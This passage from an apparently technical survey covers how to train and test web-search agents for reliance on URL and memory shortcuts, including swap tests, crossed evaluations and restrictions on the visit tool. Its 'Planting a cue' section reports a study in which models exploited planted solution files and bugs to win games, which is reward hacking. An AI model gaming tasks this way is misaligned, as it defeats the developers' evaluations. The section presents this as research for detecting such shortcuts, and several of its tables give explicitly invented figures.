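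Unusual names could make documents hard to find, so the researchers test each relation in the graph with 15 search queries and keep it only if at least five return the target document. Such a check matters for any renamed collection, because a search model trained on ordinary text may handle invented names poorly. The agent could then fail for reasons unrelated to its choices.

Invented names can also resemble real ones too closely. In SearchGym's illustration, Jackerimu Bellator was born in "Londomn", which a model could easily mistake for London. A developer can compare each new name with a list of real ones and reject near matches.

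A model knows nothing about Jackerimu Bellator before training, but it can learn some facts during training. The 3,600 documents support about 41,000 questions of 1 to 12 steps. Even if every question had the fewest steps in its category and each step needed one document, the average document would be needed about 30 times in one pass through the questions. Training lasts five passes, with several attempts at each question. The agent may well remember facts about this small world and use them instead of searching. SearchGym's test of 642 held-out questions would not reveal this, because those questions draw on the same documents. Giving the entities new names for each pass would make the remembered facts much less useful.

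Results on real questions are better evidence, because remembering facts about fictional universities doesn't help the agent answer them. Zhang and colleagues report that a model trained in SearchGym averaged 58.56 on seven question sets answered with a Wikipedia collection. ASearcher, a search agent trained from the same base model, averaged 54.64 in its web version and 56.61 in its local one. So practice with invented entities can carry over to real ones.

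These scores give little evidence of how much the invented names contributed. SearchGym also guarantees that every question is solvable and moves from easy questions to hard ones, and either could explain the difference. Changing the starting model had a larger effect than the gap between the agents, as the same training applied to the instruction-tuned version gave an average of only 46.51. To isolate the effect of the names, an experiment would train two agents on the same documents and questions, one with real names and the other with invented names. The parallel collections in *SynthWorlds* have the right form for this.

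### Keeping the names and changing something else

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, keep real names and invent facts about the future. Their benchmark, Mind-ParaWorld, starts with 500 pairs of entities, each from a single field, such as two footballers or two phone brands. A language model writes four questions about each pair, set after the tested models' training data ends. Another model writes the individual facts that settle each question and derives the answer from them. Automatic checks removed 392 of the 2,000 questions, leaving 1,608 in 19 fields.

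A third model simulates the search engine. It returns four results per query, each with a title, a snippet and a timestamp, so the agent sees no URLs and has no pages to open. A query about a single relevant fact returns at least one result that contains it. A query that combines several facts returns four vague results, which prevents the agent from getting the answer by submitting the whole question. Chen and colleagues found that agents were good at combining evidence when they had all of it, but weaker at finding it and judging when they had enough.

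An agent can't remember a result that hasn't happened yet, but it does know the entities. If it has to predict which of two football teams will win more matches, knowing which was stronger in the past may help it guess. The benchmark also becomes less secure over time, because once a later model's training data covers the season in question, its knowledge of the real results may contradict the invented facts. For a study of URLs, the main limitation is that the design removes the URL cue by never letting the agent choose a page, which is the decision the cue would affect.

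WebDetective keeps both the names and the facts, and removes hints from the question. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Renhang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most benchmarks for describing the route to the answer in the question. An agent asked for "the doctoral adviser of the first woman to win a Nobel Prize", for example, can tell that it should find the woman first and then her adviser. WebDetective's questions give a starting entity and ask for the answer without describing the steps between them.

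In *Demystifying Deep Search*, the researchers build each question from a simple Wikipedia question that names one entity and has another as its answer. They remove the direct link between the two articles and find the shortest remaining path through other links. From each article on the path, they take the sentence that contains the next link. They keep a question only if a language model answers it correctly with all of these sentences and fails when any one is missing. People then check the remaining questions for faulty reasoning and leftover hints, which leaves a final set of 200.

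The test with missing sentences also catches questions whose answers the checking model has memorised, since it would still answer them correctly. A model that has memorised more might still answer some of the remaining questions from memory. Titles and link texts keep their real names, so an agent can still recognise a promising article by its name.

The benchmark runs in a controlled copy of Wikipedia that records what each model does. Song and colleagues tested 25 models and found that they often failed to use evidence they had found, and almost never declined to answer when the evidence was missing. A single accuracy score would not have distinguished these failures from a failure to search.

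The environments remove different cues, and none removes all of them:

| Environment | Main cue it removes | Cues that remain |
|---|---|---|
| SynthWorlds, invented version | What the model knows about real names | Titles that match names in the text, and possibly recognisable relations |
| SearchGym | Prior knowledge of the names and facts | Matching titles, and facts that the agent memorises in training |
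| Mind-ParaWorld | Knowledge of the answer, and all URLs | Real names and what they suggest about likely answers |
| WebDetective | The route described in the question, and the direct link | Real names, titles and remembered facts |

An environment like SearchGym is the closest fit for training with replaced URLs because it has separate search and visit tools, but it is also the furthest from ordinary web pages. An agent that practises only on invented entities never learns when its own knowledge is useful, such as for thinking of likely candidates to search for. A mixture of renamed and ordinary questions would give it some practice at both using its knowledge and working without it.

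### Limiting what the visit tool opens

Renaming and URL replacement both make addresses harder to guess. If addresses remain readable, the developer can still prevent visits to unlisted pages by restricting the visit tool, without changing the collection.

The simplest way to limit which pages the agent can open is to have it open search results by number. Many tools already offer this as an option. In *RIVO* (Li, Huang and Yu, 2026), for example, the tool for opening pages accepts either an identifier from the search results or a complete URL. The identifiers save the agent from copying long addresses, but they don't restrict it, because it can still type a URL. The limit works only if the tool accepts nothing but numbers.

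The numbering should continue through the episode instead of restarting at 1 for each list. *REDSearcher*'s search tool accepts several queries at once, so "result 3" could otherwise mean a different page in each list. For the agent to follow links on opened pages, those links need numbers too.

The visit tool can also keep using URLs but open only those the agent has already seen in the episode. To track these, the environment starts each episode with an empty list, or with any URLs in the question, and adds every URL that appears in a search result or an opened page.

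Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, give a stricter rule to an agent that writes research reports: "Visit only URLs returned by a successful search in an earlier turn." This excludes even links on pages the agent has opened. Because the rule is part of the prompt, the model can still type another address unless the tool blocks it.

The reward used by Zhu and colleagues may also discourage typed addresses, although this is not its purpose. A language model judges how much new evidence each opened page adds. The page visit gets credit for that evidence, and so does the earlier search that returned the page's URL. If the agent opened a page from memory, only the visit would earn credit. Adding the credit for searches raised the average score on four benchmarks from 59.7 to 60.4, though the score on one of them fell. These scores measure report quality, so the effect on typed addresses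 is inferred from how the reward works.

The mildest option is to ask the agent not to make up URLs. *REDSearcher* does this for its second agent, which handles questions with images. The description of that agent's page-reading tool recommends links from the task, from search results and from pages it has already read, and adds, "Please try to avoid constructing links out of thin air." The text-only agent's visit tool has no such request. As with prompts that warn against relying on URLs, training on the reward may lead the agent to ignore the request.

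| Rule | What it blocks | Useful behaviour it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Open pages by number only | All typed addresses | Going straight to a known site, or changing part of an address |
| Open only URLs from search results | Typed addresses and links found on pages | The same, and following links |
| Open only URLs from search results or opened pages | Typed addresses the agent has not seen | Going straight to a known site, or changing part of an address |
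| Ask the model not to invent links | Nothing reliably | Little |

The last column matters most for agents that will work on the live web. Someone who needs a company's annual report may reasonably go straight to the company's website. If the 2024 report is at `/reports/2024`, trying `/reports/2025` is also sensible. If the training environment always blocks such attempts, the agent will learn to stop making them.

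A compromise is to let the agent type the address of a site's home page but not of a page within it. The agent can then go to a company's website and look for the report from there. Typing `en.wikipedia.org` helps it very little, since the home page is unlikely to mention Gabriel Lippmann. This exception only makes sense if the official sites are in the collection and keep their real addresses. If the environment replaces every URL, real addresses don't work, and the agent has to practise going to known sites in a different environment.

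Under all of these rules, the agent can still search for a name. After reading that Lippmann was Curie's adviser, it can search for "Gabriel Lippmann" and open the first result, which takes one extra call. It can also still test several guesses, and in *REDSearcher* it can search for all of them in a single call. But limiting which pages the agent can open gives it practice at searching and ensures that the search engine can find any page it opens.

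Training should also count refusals separately from tool failures. Otherwise, *REDSearcher* would leave an attempt full of refusals out of its update. The attempt's reward would still count towards the group's average, but the model would not learn to avoid the refused visits. The refusal message should be the same for all pages so that it doesn't reveal what the collection contains.

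## Testing whether a trained agent still relies on the cue

Rewriting addresses, renaming entities and restricting the visit tool all change what an agent experiences in training, but they don't guarantee what it learns, so a developer has to test the trained agent. The tests vary widely in cost. The cost estimates assume 500 questions and 95 tool calls per episode, which is about the average number of calls for *REDSearcher*.

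| Test | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Rate of unlisted visits | Logs that the developer already has |
| Swap test | About 800 single decisions, with no full episodes |
| Held-out templates | 500 episodes per address format, or about 47,500 tool calls |
| Crossed evaluation | A second training run, then 2,000 episodes |
| Live-web evaluation | 500 episodes per agent, with a paid search engine |

### Counting unlisted visits

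Once the addresses are in a standard form, a program can count unlisted visits by comparing each visit call in the logs with the addresses the agent had already seen in that episode. The count should include visits that the environment refused. The program should set aside addresses that are only a character or two different from one the agent had seen, since these are probably copying errors.

Measuring the share of unlisted visits before and after training is more informative than measuring it once. If the share rises from 2% before reinforcement learning to 11% afterwards, and nearly all the new unlisted visits go to `en.wikipedia.org/wiki/` followed by a name, the agent has learned to write Wikipedia addresses instead of searching for the pages. The same count could help explain why tool calls fell during *REDSearcher*'s training. If unlisted visits rose over the same period, the agent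 may have been opening pages from memory rather than searching more efficiently.

An agent trained on addresses that change with every attempt should make almost no unlisted visits, because such visits always failed during training. But the developer should repeat the count with real URLs, because the agent can still construct Wikipedia addresses and may start doing so again once they work.

Search queries can reveal a similar habit. *DeepStress* (2026), which tests search agents on deliberately degraded documents, counts queries that name a source, for instance with a `site:` operator or the word "Wikipedia". An agent that cannot enter URLs might use such queries to reach the same pages. But some agents in the study named sources more often when the documents they received were less trustworthy, which is sensible, so the developer needs to compare the rate with that of the same model before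 training.

An agent that always opens the first Wikipedia result makes no unlisted visits, so this test would miss its preference. A high rate of unlisted visits is not always bad, since typing a known address is sometimes sensible.

### The swap test

A swap test exchanges URLs between pages and leaves the page text unchanged. Song and colleagues' experiment with swapped sources, described earlier, is the closest precedent, although their agents could not open pages.

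The developer can run the test on single decisions taken from saved episodes:

1. Find result lists that contain an evidence page from Wikipedia and a distractor from another site.
2. Give the agent the saved history up to that point, with the original list, and record which page it opens next.
3. Give it the same history again, but with the two addresses exchanged, and record its choice.

If the agent chooses pages by their text, it will open the evidence page equally often before and after the addresses are swapped. If it relies on the addresses, it will open that page less often after the swap.

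A swap test must keep the results in the same order, or the developer could mistake an effect of rank for an effect of the URL. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of how the presentation of documents affects citations, describes one travel query for which two pages both stated the relevant fee of $120. An agent based on GPT-5.4 cited one of these pages when the researchers moved it to first place in the results, but not when it was in fifth. This was true of both versions of the page's text that they tried. It also helps to balance the sample so that the Wikipedia address starts above the other one in half of the lists.

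Exchanging complete URLs can make a result's title contradict its address. If the result titled "Gabriel Lippmann" has an address ending in `/Pierre_Curie`, the agent may avoid it because of the mismatch. To test the host alone, the developer can exchange the hosts and path styles but keep each page's name in its own address.

The starting model needs the same test, because it may already prefer some sources. Khan and colleagues found such preferences in models without this kind of training, and the strength varied by type of source, with more variation among news outlets than among shops or publication venues. Suppose the test uses 400 lists and gives these invented results:

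| Model | Opens the evidence page with its Wikipedia address | Opens it with the other address | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before search training | 58% | 52% | 6 points |
| After search training | 62% | 47% | 15 points |

The trained agent relies on the host, and training accounts for about 9 of the 15 points. Without the first row, the developer might attribute the whole preference to the training environment.

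The test covers one decision at a time, so it cannot show how much the preference affects final answers. An agent that opens the wrong page may open the right one next, using one extra call. The test also cannot show whether the preference is harmful, because that depends on how well a page's host predicts whether the page contains the evidence where the agent will be used.

### Held-out templates

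An agent trained on URLs made from templates may have memorised which templates tended to belong to evidence pages. To check this, the developer runs the agent on the same questions with URLs made from training templates, with URLs made from templates kept out of training, and with opaque identifiers. The page texts and search results stay the same.

Scores of 56%, 55% and 54% would suggest that the agent depends little on the particular templates, while 56%, 49% and 49% would suggest that it had learned to recognise some of them.

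If the training and held-out templates both use biography-style addresses for people, the domain is still a cue, and an agent that relies on it will do equally well on both. A second version of the test therefore assigns the held-out templates to pages at random, regardless of domain. If the score falls only in this version, the agent was probably relying on the domain.

Neither version tests how the agent treats real addresses. An agent may ignore every invented host and still favour `en.wikipedia.org` when that host appears again, because nothing in its training discouraged this existing preference.

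### Crossed evaluation

Suppose an agent trained on original URLs scores 60% with original URLs and 48% with rewritten ones. The drop may be due to losing a shortcut, but the agent also hasn't trained on the new addresses. It might miscopy a code, avoid an unknown site or waste steps looking for the real one. The models that Hwang and colleagues tested similarly left a local copy of Reddit to look for the real site.

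A crossed evaluation helps to separate these explanations. The developer trains two agents from the same starting model, on the same questions and for the same number of updates. One sees original URLs and the other sees rewritten ones. Both then answer the same new questions with each kind of URL. Here are invented results for 500 questions:

| Agent trained on | Score with original URLs | Score with rewritten URLs | Drop |
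|---|---|---|---|
| Original URLs | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Rewritten URLs | 57% | 56% | 1 point |

A shortcut explains the results better than lack of practice or difficult URLs. When the original URLs are replaced with rewritten ones, the first agent, which could have learned the shortcut, loses 11 more points than the second, which could not. The second agent scores only one point lower with rewritten URLs than with original ones. If rewritten URLs were difficult for any agent to use, it would lose many more points. If lack of practice were the main problem, it would do worse with the original URLs, which were missing from its training.

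This comparison does not fully rule out unfamiliarity. Language models see many Wikipedia addresses before any search training, so original URLs are always less strange to the second agent than rewritten ones are to the first. The developer can also give the first agent real hosts swapped at random between pages, so that they look familiar but no longer predict evidence. If its score still falls to about 48%, unfamiliar addresses cannot be the main cause. If it stays near 60%, the agent was not relying on the host, and its drop with rewritten URLs must come from the path or from unfamiliarity.

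**How certain the drops are.** Both scores for an agent come from the same questions, so the calculation depends on the questions where its two results differ. Let $b$ be the number it solves only with original URLs, $c$ the number it solves only with rewritten URLs, and $n$ the total number of questions. The drop and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

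Suppose the first agent solves 80 questions only with original URLs and 20 only with rewritten ones. Its drop is 60 / 500 = 12 points, with an interval of 8.2 to 15.8. The corresponding counts for the second agent are 30 and 25, which give a drop of 1 point and an interval of −1.9 to 3.9. If we treat the two drops as independent, the interval for the 11-point difference between them is 6.2 to 15.8. (A more exact calculation would compare all four results question by question.)

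The second agent's interval includes zero, but it also includes a drop of 3.9 points, so the test does not prove that rewriting the URLs removed the agent's reliance on them. If the developer had decided in advance to accept a drop of up to 3 points, the test would be inconclusive.

More questions would narrow the interval. The second agent's results differ on 11% of questions, and its drop is 2 points below the limit. At the same rates, the upper end of the interval reaches 3 points when

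$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times (0.11 - 0.01^2)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}060$$

If the true drop is 1 point, the upper end would still be above 3 points by chance about half of the time with 1,060 questions. The developer would need about 2,160 questions for an 80% chance of a conclusive result.

Agents also sometimes answer the same question differently under identical conditions. Some of the 55 questions on which the second agent's results differ would probably have differed anyway, so a difference on a single question doesn't establish that the agent relied on the URL. Running each question several times would reduce this noise.

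These intervals also don't account for the randomness of training. Two agents trained in the same way can behave differently, so a careful developer would train two or three per condition and check that the 11-point difference is larger than the usual variation between runs. This takes a lot of compute. A smaller model would need less, but the result might not apply to a larger one.

In the crossed evaluation, the first agent scores 3 points higher with original URLs, and the second scores 8 points higher with rewritten ones. Both comparisons use the offline collection, so they do not show which agent is better for users.

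### Live-web evaluation

The final test is to run both agents on the live web. They should use the same search engine and answer the same questions at about the same time, because results change from day to day. The developer should also block sites that might publish the answers. Deng and colleagues, for example, block Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets.

A preference for Wikipedia should do the most damage on questions whose evidence is elsewhere, so those questions need a separate score. These results are invented:

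| Agent trained on | Evidence on Wikipedia | Evidence elsewhere | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original URLs | 54% | 34% | 44% |
| Rewritten URLs | 52% | 42% | 47% |

The averages differ by 3 points, but the difference is 8 points on questions that cannot be answered from Wikipedia. With only 250 questions in each group, even the 8-point difference would be quite uncertain.

The search engine, the pages and often the questions differ between offline and live tests, so a gap between an agent's two scores can't be attributed to URLs alone. Comparing two agents in the same live setting avoids this problem.

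Several researchers have trained agents offline and tested them on live search. None of their experiments isolates the effect of URLs.

In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on ClueWeb22, a fixed collection of web pages, then tested them with a live search service on seven sets of questions. The smaller model averaged 43.9% before any search training, 55.2% after imitating recorded episodes and 66.0% after reinforcement learning. The larger model averaged 59.8%, 64.1% and 71.3% at the same stages.

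The agents clearly learned something that works on live search. But Coelho and colleagues do not report the same agents' scores on these questions in the offline collection, so the size of any loss is unknown. They also removed the tool for visiting URLs and had the search tool return passages from the pages, so their agents never chose a URL to open.

Good results with live search do not rule out a shortcut, either for the agents trained in *Qwen-AgentWorld* or for those in three other papers. *SAGE* (2026) replaces Wikipedia search with Google Search at test time and describes the results on three benchmarks as a promising trend, but its agents receive only the top three snippets for each query. *ProMMSearchAgent* reports that its locally trained model retained over 96% of the performance of the model trained online. Zhang and colleagues report that their agent trained in simulation beat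 one trained on the web by 3.89 points on one live benchmark and 17.00 on another.

*SearchMaster* (2026) trains agents on an offline collection of about 15 million documents and tests them on five live benchmarks and a second offline collection from a different source. If an agent does well on both offline collections but badly on the live web, the live tools or pages are a more likely cause than dependence on one collection. If it does badly on the second collection, the developer can investigate without paying for live searches.

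### Planting a cue to check the tests

If all the tests find nothing, the agent may not rely on addresses, or the tests may be too weak to detect that it does. A positive control helps distinguish these cases. The developer adds a known URL cue to the environment, trains an agent there and checks that the tests detect the agent's reliance on it.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) uses planted opportunities to measure reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw instead of doing the task as intended. The researchers gave language models text-based games and a simulated file system. In some games one of the files contained the solution, and in others the game's source code had a bug that made winning easier. Because the researchers knew where each opportunity was, a program could record when an agent used it, and no human or other model had to judge the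 agent's behaviour.

In one study, twelve models were tested on 21 games, in runs of three games each. On average, the models used a planted opportunity in 17.2% of runs. The rate varied from 3.8% for editing the opponent's instructions to 34.8% for exploiting a bug. Each model's rate also varied by type of opportunity, so finding that a model doesn't rely on one cue is little evidence that it ignores another. For instance, GPT-5.4 never read the solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of runs.

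Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. They leave web agents to future work, so the following adaptation is untested.

Suppose a developer invents the host `northgate.example` and assigns it to 90% of evidence pages and 30% of distractors. Its odds ratio is 21, the same as Wikipedia's in the earlier example. The other pages get a variety of invented hosts. After training, the agent should prefer `northgate.example` in the swap test, and randomly exchanging that host's addresses between pages should lower the agent's score.

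If the tests find nothing, the agent may not have learned the cue. The model has no prior associations with an invented host, so it may learn the cue more slowly than it would learn to prefer Wikipedia. To rule this out, the developer can fine-tune another copy of the agent on episodes that always open the marked page first, confirm on new lists that the copy follows the mark, and run the tests on it. If they still find nothing, the tests are failing to detect a cue that the copy uses.

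Planting weaker cues shows how sensitive the tests are. The developer might find that the swap test detects a host with an odds ratio of 5 but misses one with an odds ratio of 2. Finding nothing in the real agent would then not rule out weak reliance. The developer should also include a host that is equally common among evidence pages and distractors. If the tests detect a preference for that host, the result may be a false positive, although the agent could also have picked up the preference by chance.

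### Codes in the page text

An agent can answer correctly without reading the evidence page, by remembering the fact or guessing from the names in a result list. Testers can check for this by hiding codes in the page text.

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, used such codes to study how commercial AI search services handle web pages. They placed unguessable codes in pages on their own servers, then asked each service to quote them. A correct code showed that the service had read the page rather than guessed or recalled its contents. Some pages had five codes at known depths, to show how much of the page the service read. They found, for example, that xAI's service read only the first 0.5 MB of a page.

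A developer can use the same method offline. An evidence page could state that an archive holds Gabriel Lippmann's thesis under the number `K7-4Q9-XM2`, and the question could ask for that number. The number must not appear in the title, URL or snippet, and it should change in every episode so that the agent can't remember it from training.

The visit log shows which pages the agent opened. If the agent gives the code, that also shows that the text reached the agent and that the agent used it. This matters when a second model summarises each page, because the summary may leave out the code. If the agent opens the right page but doesn't give the code, the developer should check the summary before attributing the failure to the agent.

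Chen and colleagues also asked successive questions about different codes on the same page. If a service answered the second question correctly without fetching the page again, it must have kept the page and not just its earlier answer. A similar pair of questions would show whether an agent can return to a page it opened much earlier in an episode or remembers only what it noted at the time.

Codes cannot show how the agent chose the page. An agent that opens every Wikipedia result and reads it carefully will find the code, so the swap test is still needed. Questions about archive numbers are also unlike most real questions, and an agent may read more carefully when it knows it has to find an exact string.

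### Measures of search effort and memory

Deng and colleagues measure how much searching a set of questions requires. They use three figures, all calculated from successful episodes:

- The solving cost is the average number of searches.
- The answer hit time is the average step at which the correct answer first appears, either in a search result or in the model's own text.
- The prior-shortcut rate is the share of episodes in which the model names the answer before any search result contains it.

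The same strong agent attempted 200 questions from each of several datasets. The table shows four of these datasets, including OpenSeeker, an open training set, and FORT, the paper's own dataset.

| Measure | FORT | *REDSearcher* | OpenSeeker | DeepResearch-9K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving cost (searches) | 141.0 | 92.1 | 84.7 | 47.8 |
| Answer hit time (step) | 46.9 | 18.7 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| Prior-shortcut rate | 11.0% | 11.8% | 31.9% | 27.2% |

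An agent can search for a long time even when the answer is easy to find. On *REDSearcher*'s questions, the agent averaged 92 searches, but the answer first appeared at about step 19. The agent may have used the later searches to check the answer or follow false leads.

How late the answer appears in an episode seems to matter for training. Deng and colleagues compared models trained on equally long episodes, with a solving cost of 140. Models trained on FORT, where the answer appeared at step 47, scored 52.9% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, compared with 49.5% for models trained on other open data, where it appeared at step 22. The questions also differed in other ways, so the answer's later appearance may not explain the whole gain.

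None of these figures measures whether an agent relies on URLs. An answer in a search result counts as a hit whether it appears in the address, the title or the snippet. A developer could record these three locations separately and count the episodes in which the agent submits a name from the result list without opening an evidence page. Deng and colleagues also point out that the prior-shortcut rate probably underestimates how often a model relies on memory, because a model can use what it remembers without naming the answer early.

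*REDSearcher* checks for memory differently, by testing each agent with and without tools. Its own agent had the lowest score of the systems compared when it had no tools, and improved substantially with them. Several other strong agents still answered some questions without tools. The developers conclude that the improvement from using tools measures search skill better than the final score does, since some of the other agents' success may come from memorised facts or from benchmark questions in their training data.

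Comparing the agent's performance with and without tools doesn't separate good searching from URL shortcuts. The agent needs tools to open the first Wikipedia result or an address it remembers, so these shortcuts would also contribute to the improvement. The developer could add a third condition, with tools available but the URLs rewritten. A much lower score with rewritten URLs than with the original ones would suggest that the agent relies on addresses, though only a crossed evaluation could rule out that the drop came from unfamiliarity with the new URLs.

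### Why a probe is not enough

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. For example, a developer could record the activations just before the agent chooses a result, then train a probe to predict whether each page came from Wikipedia.

A probe accuracy of 97% would show that the activations contain information about the source, which is unsurprising if the agent has just processed `en.wikipedia.org`. But a language model represents many things that don't affect its next action. The probe would still succeed if the agent chose entirely by comparing snippets with the question. Similarly, a probe might have detected the source tags in the activations of the neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied, even though the network barely relied on them.

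A probe can also succeed when the agent sees no real URLs, because Wikipedia articles have a recognisable style. In the crossed evaluation, a probe might identify Wikipedia pages equally well in both agents, even though only one of them scores much lower when the addresses change. A failed probe does not prove that the agent ignores the cue, because the information may be present in a form that a small classifier cannot detect.

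To test whether the agent's choice depends on this information, the developer has to change the information and see whether the choice changes. The developer can alter the activations that the probe uses, so that the rest of the model processes a Wikipedia page as if it came from another site. But those activations may also carry information about the page's subject or quality, and altering that information could change the choice too. The swap test is easier to interpret because it changes only the address.
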